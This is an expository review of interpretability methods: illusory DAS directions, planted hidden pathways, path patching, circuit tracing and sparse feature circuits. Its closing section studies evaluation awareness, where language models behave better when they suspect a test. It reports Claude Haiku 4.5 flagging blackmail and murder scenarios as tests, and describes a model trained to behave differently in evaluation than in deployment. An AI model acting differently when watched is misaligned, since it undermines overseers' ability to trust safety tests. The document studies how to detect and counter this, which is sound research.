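Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train one direction in the neurons of that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They then removed the part of each direction that later components can't read and patched along what was left. For the residual stream, they removed the part that the three main heads using the information can't read. They scored each patch by the percentage of the logit difference it removed. At 100% the two names are equally likely, and above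 100% the model prefers the wrong one.

| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction from DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream passes these checks. The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when its unread part is removed, and patching the entire MLP activation slightly helps the model give the correct name. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so finding such a direction is weak evidence of what the MLP has learned.

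The same problem affects edits to a model's knowledge. Meng and colleagues developed a way to replace one fact with another by changing the weights of a single MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, these edits act much like an intervention along a direction with a large disconnected part. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

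### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that these directions simply reflect how networks represent information.

Wu and colleagues argue first that the test also rejects good explanations. In the original example by Makelov and colleagues, the layer has a third neuron, n3 = x, and the output is 2·n2 + n3, so (0, 0, 1) is the genuine direction. The output depends only on activations along (0, 2, 1), and the component of the genuine direction along that vector is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patch with this component from input 5 into input 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect survives.

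But this result depends on the vector's length, and patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the activations become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the genuine direction passes. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. The misleading direction passes as well, because this output depends on a single direction, and any patch along it gives the source's answer. We therefore can't use the three-neuron network to judge whether the test is reliable. Their more general point still holds, because activations usually vary along some directions that don't affect the next layer, so a drop in the effect doesn't prove that the route is wrong.

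They also question the results for GPT-2. The patch in the MLP made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. But the patch also removed 46.7% of the logit difference, which averages about 3.5 on this task, so it changed the odds by a factor of roughly five. The same percentage could mean very little if the model had almost no preference, since lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 already removes about half of the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often contribute to the same task, and three patches of this size would reverse the answer.

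The criticism of the experiments on factual recall is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so a direction could succeed just by making the model return the other answer, and it had no other facts to generalize to. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

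The two groups partly agree. Wu and colleagues' own search found the position information in the residual stream (70% accuracy) and hardly any in the MLP (4%). The groups disagree about how to describe a direction that has an effect when patched alone but none as part of the whole layer. In the two-neuron example, we could say that the layer does nothing, or that it holds x twice, once along (0.71, 0.71), which adds x to the output, and once along (0.71, −0.71), which subtracts x. Both descriptions fit every ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues prefer the first because they think strong features that cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common. They would also be surprised if every MLP layer between two communicating components took part in the task.

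Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this into a general check. They prove that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have an opposing effect. In the two-neuron example, the two diagonal directions have effects of +4 and −4, and the whole layer has an effect of 0.

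On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in language models, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the entire input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. An excess means that a larger effect is not better evidence, though it doesn't prove that the patch used a dormant pathway. Researchers can check for an excess by patching the whole state at the same site, which requires no training.

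### Harmless and pernicious departures

Interventions other than patching one direction can also move a network away from its natural states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, tested three common methods: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with their reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. All three produced states further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural states was.

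Swapping individual neurons has the same problem. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first neuron from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its center. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps will produce a state outside any convex region unless the region is a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes.

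Exact matches are rare, as Mishra and colleagues proved for steering, so we need to know which departures matter. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if nothing downstream responds to it. A change to n1 in the two-neuron layer is one example. They call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output after the intervention.

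They illustrate this with a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. A layer with activations (a, b, c, d) feeds three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network answers A if the three units add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural states. The average of the A states minus the average of the B states is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this vector to a B state should turn the answer into A:

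| State | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B plus the vector | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B plus the vector | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

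The intervention succeeds on both B states. On the first, it works only through unit 3, which is zero on every natural input. On the second, it works through unit 1, which the network also uses to recognize the first A state. So the same vector can work by a wrong route on one input and a familiar route on another, and a 100% success rate doesn't reveal the difference.

A hidden pathway may also have effects that the experiment doesn't test. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number representing the context. After the intervention on the first B state, the network answers A when this number is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without an intervention, the network never answers C when the number is below 1. A researcher who tries only contexts below 0.75 would miss this problem.

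Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. The table supports the claim that adding the vector makes the network answer A, but the first B state provides no support for the claim that the network normally uses this vector to recognize class A.

Grant and colleagues also added a penalty to DAS that keeps altered states close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced departures from natural states without lowering accuracy. They caution that smaller departures don't rule out hidden pathways, and they had no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

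### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

Such a method is hard to develop because nobody knows which interventions on a real model succeed by the wrong route. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this by planting hidden pathways in four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). In one task, the model chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

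Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

Here x is the input to an MLP layer downstream of the site, u is a fixed direction, and b is slightly more than the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore outputs zero on all of those prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged. If an intervention pushes u·x above b, the unit becomes active and shifts the logits. Liu and Chen can then switch off the planted units and repeat the intervention. If it succeeded before but fails without them, it had succeeded by the wrong route.

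They planted four types of pathway:

- New units that are normally at zero.
- Extra input to one existing neuron.
- Extra input spread over 64 existing neurons.
- Extra input spread over 128 neurons, with each neuron limited to its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unusual.

The tests covered 928 configurations of models, tasks, sites and pathways, with 1,405,500 interventions in total. The interventions included whole-state patches, difference-of-means vectors at various strengths, and several versions of DAS.

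### Distance from natural states fails as a warning sign

An obvious way to detect a wrong route is to measure how far the altered state is from natural ones. Liu and Chen score such detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen wrong-route success than to a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For example, if two wrong-route successes are at distances 2 and 5 from the natural states and two genuine ones are at 3 and 6, the wrong-route success is further away in only one of the four possible pairs (5 against 3), so the AUROC is 0.25.

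On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and type of pathway, so wrong-route successes were usually closer to the natural states than genuine ones were. On verb agreement, the measures' AUROCs never exceeded 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that planted pathways allow a small, ordinary-looking change to alter the answer, whereas a genuine success often requires a larger change. The measures did better when Liu and Chen included failed interventions, but that doesn't help a researcher interpret a success.

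Other measures at the site were inconsistent. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction, had AUROCs from 0.28 to 0.82. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, uses this distance to flag suspicious patches, then treats a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is large. Liu and Chen's results suggest that such a rule can miss wrong-route successes whose altered states look ordinary.

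### Clamping what comes downstream

Liu and Chen propose a test called Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), which checks whether an answer depends on unusual activity downstream:

1. Run the unaltered model on natural prompts and record the range of each downstream MLP neuron at the last token, separately for each answer.
2. Make the intervention and note which answer the model gives.
3. Repeat the intervention, but clamp every downstream neuron to its natural range for that answer. A neuron above its range is set to the top of it, for example.
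4. Measure how much of the logit difference disappears, and divide by the typical logit difference on natural prompts.

Suppose natural prompts typically have a logit difference of 3. An intervention produces a difference of 4 in favor of "she", and clamping reduces it to 1. The HPC is (4 − 1)/3 = 1, so the unusual activity contributed as much as the model's normal preference. If the departure is harmless because nothing downstream responds to it, clamping removes nothing extra.

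For the three types of pathway that push single neurons out of range, clamping had AUROCs from 0.82 to 1.00 on every model and both tasks. This is partly by construction, since clamping a new unit to its natural range of zero is almost the same as switching it off. Liu and Chen therefore treat these three types as a sanity check. The fourth type is a harder test, because every neuron stays in range. For it, they also tried moving each layer's activations toward the closest natural ones before clamping. These are the results on the pronoun task:

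| Model | Distance at the site, all pathways | Clamping, out-of-range pathways | Clamping, in-range pathways | Moving toward natural activations, then clamping, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

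The extra step helps with in-range pathways in the Pythia models, but none of the detectors was reliable for these pathways in Qwen on this task.

### Trained searches end up in hidden pathways

Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search (DAS) on models with planted out-of-range pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes got more than half of their effect from the planted units. On verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. When they barred the search from the directions that carried most of the genuine information, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of the pronoun examples, mostly through planted pathways. A high score from a trained search is therefore weak evidence about the network's own mechanism if an easier pathway is available.

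Penalizing unusual downstream activity during training partly prevented interventions in GPT-2 from succeeding through planted units. The success rate on the pronoun task fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, but the share of successes that relied on planted units fell from nearly all to less than 5%. The penalty didn't fix the restricted search, whose remaining successes on this task still came almost entirely from planted units.

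### What happens in unmodified models

These results show what hidden pathways can do, but not how often real models have them. Liu and Chen therefore ran the clamping test on the same four models without planted units. For ordinary patches, difference-of-means vectors and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes had an HPC above 1 in any model and task. In Pythia-6.9B, they also ran the restricted search, excluding only the clean DAS direction and one main component of the activations. It succeeded 2,232 times, never with an HPC above 1. Liu and Chen suggest that the genuine information extends beyond a few directions, as Wu and colleagues had argued.

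Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one or four components excluded, 30% to 32% of the restricted search's successes on verb agreement had an HPC above 1 (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), as did 12% to 14% on pronouns. All of these occurred at the last token in layer 20 and involved neurons that are active on ordinary inputs but were now outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call them only candidates for wrong-route successes, because they can't switch off a pathway they didn't plant and because later layers may react to the clamping itself.

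The low rates elsewhere suggest that one kind of hidden pathway is rare, the kind that pushes single neurons out of range. In the models with planted units, an HPC above 1 caught 80% to 94% of wrong-route successes when single neurons went out of range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed in range. The test also doesn't cover pathways through attention heads or at other token positions. Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer misleading directions than inside MLP layers. Liu and Chen's results therefore don't settle how common the effect is where Makelov and colleagues found it.

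### Do behavioral tests have this problem?

A behavioral test on a natural input can't reach its answer by a wrong route in this sense, because the network is unaltered. Any calculation that produces the answer is one the network really performs on that input. The output doesn't show which calculation the network used, but the test doesn't require us to know that.

An intervention supports a claim about the network's normal mechanism only if the network processes the altered state the way it processes natural ones. Researchers can't confirm this from the output, because the two-neuron network can output 5 either when the input is 5 or when a patch activates a dormant neuron. They need further evidence from inside the network, such as each neuron's natural range, which Liu and Chen had to record before clamping.

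A pathway also counts as hidden only relative to the prompts researchers have tried. Liu and Chen made sure their planted units were inactive on the benchmark prompts, but another prompt might activate them. If so, an intervention that activates the units is misleading about how the model answers the benchmark, but it shows something the model could do on an untested input.

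## What is gained by measuring downstream activations instead of outputs?

When researchers clamp neurons downstream of an intervention to look for hidden pathways, they still score the result by the network's output. In other experiments, the researcher changes one site in the network and records what happens at a later one. These experiments are relevant to the skeptic's first premise, that researchers measure the effect of an intervention from the network's outputs.

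### Effects that cancel

Suppose that an attention head outputs h = 2, and that two units in the next layer determine the answer:

network 1: u1 = h, u2 = h + 3

network 2: u1 = 2, u2 = 5

output (both networks) = u2 − u1

We ablate the head by setting h to zero:

| | u1 | u2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, intact | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Network 1, head ablated | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Network 2, intact | 2 | 5 | 3 |
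| Network 2, head ablated | 2 | 5 | 3 |

In network 1, both units use the head's output h but their changes cancel, while in network 2 nothing uses the head. Changing h therefore doesn't affect the output of either network, so we can't tell them apart by intervening on the head and measuring only the output. We can if we measure the units one layer earlier, because their activations change with h only in network 1.

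Self-repair can hide effects in a similar way. When we ablate a head, the output may barely change even though the activations of the later heads that compensate for it change a lot.

### Patching a single path

Path patching changes only what one component receives from another, and everything else receives the original activation. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for distinguishing two arrangements of components A, B and C. In mediation, A affects C only through B. In amplification, A affects C directly, and B also reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Let A be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run:

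| What we corrupt | Mediation (B = 3A, C = B) | Amplification (B = 2A, C = A + B) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 3 |
| A, for everything downstream | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| only what C receives directly from A | 3 | 2 |

Corrupting A gives the same result in both cases. Corrupting B lowers C in both, by different amounts, but in a real network B also reads many other components, so the amounts rarely reveal how the components are connected. The path patch in the last row does reveal this, because it has an effect only if A connects directly to C.

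In the imaginary "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, noising shows that the vector for "Peace" is necessary, but not which component depends on it. Restoring only the paths from "Nobel" to the attention head and from "Peace" to the neuron brings back "Prize", so the neuron depends on "Peace" and the head doesn't.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths. They take a network with two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its result to a running total:

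G(x) = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. They give each appearance its own label, so that each path can have its own input:

G(x0, x1, x2, x3) = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

Suppose that f0 doubles its input and f1 squares its input. With x = 1 everywhere, the output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. If we patch f0 as a whole with its value for x = 3, the output rises by 44, to 56. If we set only x3 to 3, the output is 49 + 2 + 1 = 52. If we set only x1 to 3, it is 9 + 6 + 1 = 16. So 40 of the 44-point rise goes through f1, and 4 goes straight to the output.

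The researchers used the method to test the standard explanation of induction heads, which continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model predicts "athan". According to the explanation, an earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head looks for a token whose mark matches the current token and copies it. The researchers scored the explanation on a scale where 0% means it does no better than ignoring the induction heads and 100% means it reproduces the model's loss on every token. The simplest version scored 28.2%, and allowing for information that other early heads add to the same tokens raised the score to 48.6%. The researchers could also see that this improved version explained what the induction head copies (86.2%) better than how it finds the right token (55.8%).

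Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still measured the loss, which depends on the output. Path patching narrows the intervention, whatever the researcher then measures.

### Checking predictions about later features

Measuring later activations is most useful when researchers have predicted which ones should change. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) get such predictions from a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers using a large set of features. Few features are active at once, and many respond to something recognizable, such as mentions of Texas. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder to form a replacement model. For each prompt, they then draw an attribution graph showing how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

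The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress or amplify a feature by changing the original model's MLP outputs, then check whether later features change as predicted.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, measured downstream activations in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals. Either account could explain the loss of "Austin", but the changes in later features help distinguish them. The "Texas" features became less active, while the features for saying a capital hardly changed. Suppressing the "capital"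 features instead made the features for saying a capital less active and hardly changed the "Texas" features.

These results show that "Dallas" features influence "Texas" features, but not that the model uses the "Texas" features to answer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The evidence for two-step reasoning depends on measuring both the downstream features and the answer. The researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two steps.

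### How well did the predictions hold?

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more systematically by ablating every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The rank correlation between the size of one feature's predicted influence on another and the size of the actual change was 0.72. This shows that the graphs are fairly good at predicting which features will change most, but not whether they predict the direction of the change.

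Researchers made the same changes in a replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the two effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The replacement model's errors grew over the following layers, and its predictions many layers ahead were much worse.

Some of the agreement between the graph and the measured activations is guaranteed. Suppose the graph shows that feature A excites feature B, which excites feature C, which makes some word more likely. Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns and the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer. The effect of A on B is then the same sum that produced the graph, so suppressing A lowers B "for free", as they put it. Only the effects on C and on the word test the graph. They also usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to push features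 to negative multiples of their normal values to change the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the model's output the most important check. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are among the successes.

Later work has examined the gap between the replacement model and the original network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that a transcoder can reproduce activations well and still be a poor substitute for the original network. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in an image generator, notes that a graph always agrees with experiments on the replacement model it came from, so it tests the graph's predictions by ablating features in the original. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), this only reduces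 the problem, because the ablated features still belong to the transcoder.

A change in a later feature is weak evidence unless researchers predicted it. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, traced all 4,065 active features at one layer of a model of gene activity and found 1,393,850 significant effects on later features, about 340 per feature. With so many effects, a researcher could find one to support almost any explanation. The Dallas experiment is more convincing because the researchers had labeled the features beforehand and also predicted which ones would stay the same.

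### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, also map influences between features, in their case from sparse autoencoders, but they weight each influence by its effect on the output. To score the connection from feature u to feature d, they estimate how much d would change if u changed and everything between them stayed the same, and then how much that change in d would alter the output. If changing u lowers d by 2, and each unit of d adds 0.5 to the model's preference for the right answer, the connection has a score of −1. If the output doesn't depend on d, the score is zero, however much d changes.

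In a sentence that begins "The girls that the teacher sees", the next verb has to agree with "girls", not "teacher". In Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Others detect the end of the clause about the teacher. There, information about the subject moves to the last token, and later features use it to promote the right verb form.

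"Sparse Feature Circuits" checks a circuit by mean-ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's preference for the right verb remains. Across four types of sentence, about 100 features accounted for most of the preference in Pythia, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. But the 86-node circuit labeled by hand accounted for only 21%.

This method would miss the head in network 1. Ablating the head changes the output by +2 through u1 and −2 through u2, so its total effect is zero, and the procedure first discards every component whose total effect is small. A method that selects internal features by their effect on the output can therefore still fail to detect effects that cancel.

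### Four tests of an interpretation

Palumbo and colleagues require an interpretation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers. They write the interpretation as a program with the same number of steps as the network, and define two translations for each step. One, α, turns the network's activations into the program's symbols. The other, γ, turns the symbols back into activations. Their first four axioms are:

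1. Run the network up to step i and translate its activations into symbols. They should match what the program has after step i.
2. Translate the network's activations just before step i and run only that step of the program. The result should match the network's translated activations after step i.
3. Run the program up to step i, translate its symbols into activations, and let the network finish. The network should give its usual answer.
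4. Replace only step i of the network with the program's version. The network should again give its usual answer.

Axioms 1 and 2 compare internal states, and axioms 3 and 4 compare outputs. Testing steps one at a time isn't enough, because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, up to half of all inputs could have an error somewhere. For each axiom, Palumbo and colleagues report an error rate ε, a 95% confidence upper bound on the share of inputs that violate it.

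They tested this on a small transformer trained to solve a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a formula such as

(x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2)

and the network has to say whether some choice of true and false values makes it true. In this case, setting x1 to true and x2 to false works. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network was right on 99.76% of them.

According to their interpretation, the first layer reads the formula and stores each clause. In the second layer, 34 neurons try out particular choices of values, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active. They described the neurons in two ways. In the simple version, a neuron is active if the formula is true under any of the choices on that neuron's list. The more complex version uses decision trees, which allow some choices to make a neuron less active. These were the error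 rates:

| Description of the 34 neurons | Wrong about the neurons | Changes the answer when it replaces the network's own steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

A researcher who compared only the outputs would prefer the simple description, although it is wrong about at least one neuron on many more formulas than the alternative. This is probably because one active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable", so a mistake about one neuron doesn't change the answer if another is active.

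Comparing internal states can also miss differences that affect the output. For the first layer, the program's clauses matched the network's on every test formula. But when Palumbo and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with translations of those clauses, the network's answer changed on about 4% of formulas. The original activations contained information that later steps used but that α, the mapping from activations to clauses, left out.

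Part of the agreement at the output also depended on an artificial setting for how strongly γ activated the neurons. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when translating back. Without this boost, the replacement changed the answer on 13.5% of formulas with the simple description and 24.9% with the decision trees.

### Is a downstream activation just another output?

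The skeptic can reply that researchers have only moved the end of the test. Recall that f(x) = g(h(x)), where g is everything downstream of the site. We can cut g in two:

g(h′) = g2(g1(h′))

The activations after g1 are the output of a shorter network that stops there. On this view, the Dallas experiment is a behavioral test of a model without its last layers, whose output is the activation of a "Texas" feature.

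A downstream activation is the output of a shorter network, as a skeptic might point out, but shorter networks can differ when the full networks don't. For example, two networks that add three numbers can agree on every input but compute different partial sums. If each is cut after its partial sum, then on the input (1, 2, 3) the first gives 1 + 2 = 3 and the second gives 2 + 3 = 5. If the skeptic counts the outputs of all shorter networks as behavior, then "behavior" includes everything a network computes. All the evidence would then be behavioral, but this would no longer limit what researchers can learn about mechanisms.

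The objection about labels is stronger. The final output is a readable word such as "Austin", but a downstream activation is a number, and researchers need a label to call it "Texas". They usually get that label by looking at texts on which the feature is active. Palumbo's α likewise works much like a probe. So the measurement depends on inputs twice, through the prompt in the experiment and through the texts behind the label.

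A feature's label can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues first thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, judging by the text that followed it, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They caught the mistake by checking the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and such a complete check isn't possible for a concept like refusal. A label may also fail after an intervention, when the activations differ from those that researchers used to choose it. Features also don't capture everything. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, and a change in the missing part wouldn't appear in any feature.

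If researchers fix a feature's label before the experiment, the label doesn't determine the result. The texts that led them to call a feature "Texas" don't settle whether it will become less active when they suppress "Dallas". A wrong label can mislead them about what changed, but they have still measured a real change in the network.

Feature labels derived from other texts can also add information that the task's own data lack. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession predicted the answer equally well. They labeled the 67 features in the classifier's circuit using a large collection of ordinary text and the words that each feature promotes. From the labels, they judged 55 features to be irrelevant to profession and ablated those 55. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy at identifying the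 profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Ablating random features made no difference.

### When does a change that never reaches the output matter?

If a change at some site doesn't affect the output on any input, it is irrelevant to predicting what the network will do. The disconnected neuron from the earlier two-neuron layer is an example. A researcher who claimed that the network relies on this neuron would be wrong, however clearly its activation responded.

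Researchers can define an internal match so that it ignores differences that don't affect later steps, but the comparison then depends partly on the output again. Palumbo and colleagues tested an interpretation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113, as a clock adds hours modulo 12. The interpretation matched the network perfectly when they counted two intermediate states as the same if their downstream effects were identical. It never matched when they instead rounded the values to one decimal place.

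In network 1, the head's effects on u1 and u2 cancel exactly. If further training or a different prompt switched off u1, the output would start to depend on the head in network 1 but not in network 2. Measuring activations in the next layer therefore lets us make a prediction that we couldn't make from the original outputs alone.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic also involves an internal effect that doesn't show in its answer. The model completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, but according to the attribution graph, the features for "4 + 5" push it toward saying "9". They also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate step. Without the multiplication, the push toward "9" would help produce the right answer.

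Some interventions change a model's activations before they change its output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for a possible final word are often active at the line break before the second line. Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" there in 25 poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model's own second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "rabbit" features, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." Both lines begin with "Illuminating the", so a researcher who compared only the next word would have seen no difference, although the altered plan was already present in the activations.

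## Can steering show how a model acts when it does not suspect a test?

Many language models can tell a test from ordinary use, and some behave better when they think they are in a test. A model has evaluation awareness if it represents that someone is testing it, whether or not it writes this down. This suspicion can be present in the model's activations before it affects the output, as Claude's plan for a rhyme was. Safety tests are useful only if they predict what a model does when nobody is testing it, so evaluation awareness can make them misleading.

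In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail, murder or frame someone. Its output often identified the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic left the full results out of the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. Willison (2025) quotes the passage explaining this decision. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess another frontier model because its output mentioned tests so often.

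Counting such remarks isn't enough, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

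Ideally, a tester would run the same scenario on a model that suspects nothing. Adding "this is not a test" to the prompt may not remove the suspicion, since real users rarely write that and a suspicious model could take it as another sign of a test. Steering changes the model's activations without changing the prompt, so it seems to remove the suspicion while keeping the scenario the same.

### How researchers build the vector

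The usual recipe needs only 16 pairs of short prompts. In one pair, the deployment prompt is "You are talking to a real user:" and the evaluation prompt is "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". Researchers run the model on each prompt, record the residual stream at the last token of some layer, and average the differences:

d = (1/16) Σ [h(deployment prompt) − h(evaluation prompt)]

Researchers then steer with d while the model works on the actual test. A positive strength pushes toward deployment and a negative one toward evaluation. Some define d the other way round, so they subtract it where others add it.

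Choosing the steering strength takes some trial and error. Heidari and colleagues rescaled d to the average length of the model's activations and tried strengths from −1 to 1. At some of these strengths, one model returned empty responses. Donnelly and colleagues got the best results by steering at six layers, with a strength of 12% of the activation's length at each.

The 16 pairs also determine what else the vector contains. A real user and an AI evaluator differ in whether there is a test and in whether the other party is human. The average contains both differences, plus anything the model associates with either phrase.

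Early results were encouraging but hard to interpret. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) showed that linear probes could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The probes also classified existing safety tests as evaluations, which suggests that these tests already looked artificial to the model. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering test awareness changed how often models complied with harmful requests, but the size and even the direction of the change varied between models. Nobody could check whether steering had produced the right behavior, because nobody knew how those models acted when they did not suspect a test.

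### Models with a known answer

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, solved this by training a model whose behavior outside tests they had chosen themselves. They used Python type hints, which are notes in a program about what kind of value each variable holds:

1. They trained the model on documents stating that it writes type hints during evaluation but not during deployment. The documents also stated that a particular cue always means a test.
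2. They trained it further by expert iteration, a method that repeatedly samples a model's answers and trains on the good ones, so that it used type hints in evaluation settings.
3. They built the steering vector from the original model, as it was before any of this training.
4. They gave the trained model prompts that contained the cue, and steered it toward deployment.

The trained model wrote more type hints in evaluation contexts than in deployment contexts. Steering made it act as if it were deployed, even when the prompt still contained the evaluation cue.

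This is the strongest evidence for the method. The correct result was known in advance, and the vector couldn't have captured a link between tests and type hints, because the original model had no such link. Type hints have nothing to do with harm, so there is no obvious reason why a vector that merely made the model more reckless would remove them. Steering might still remove them by damaging the model, so a control vector is necessary.

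Hua and colleagues' result may not carry over to a model that became aware of tests in ordinary training. Their documents gave the model an explicit rule connecting tests to type hints, so the model had a represented belief that the vector could change. Another model might react to features of test prompts, such as their tidy format, without representing that it is in a test. Steering against a belief the model lacks would then do little, even if the model behaves differently in deployment.

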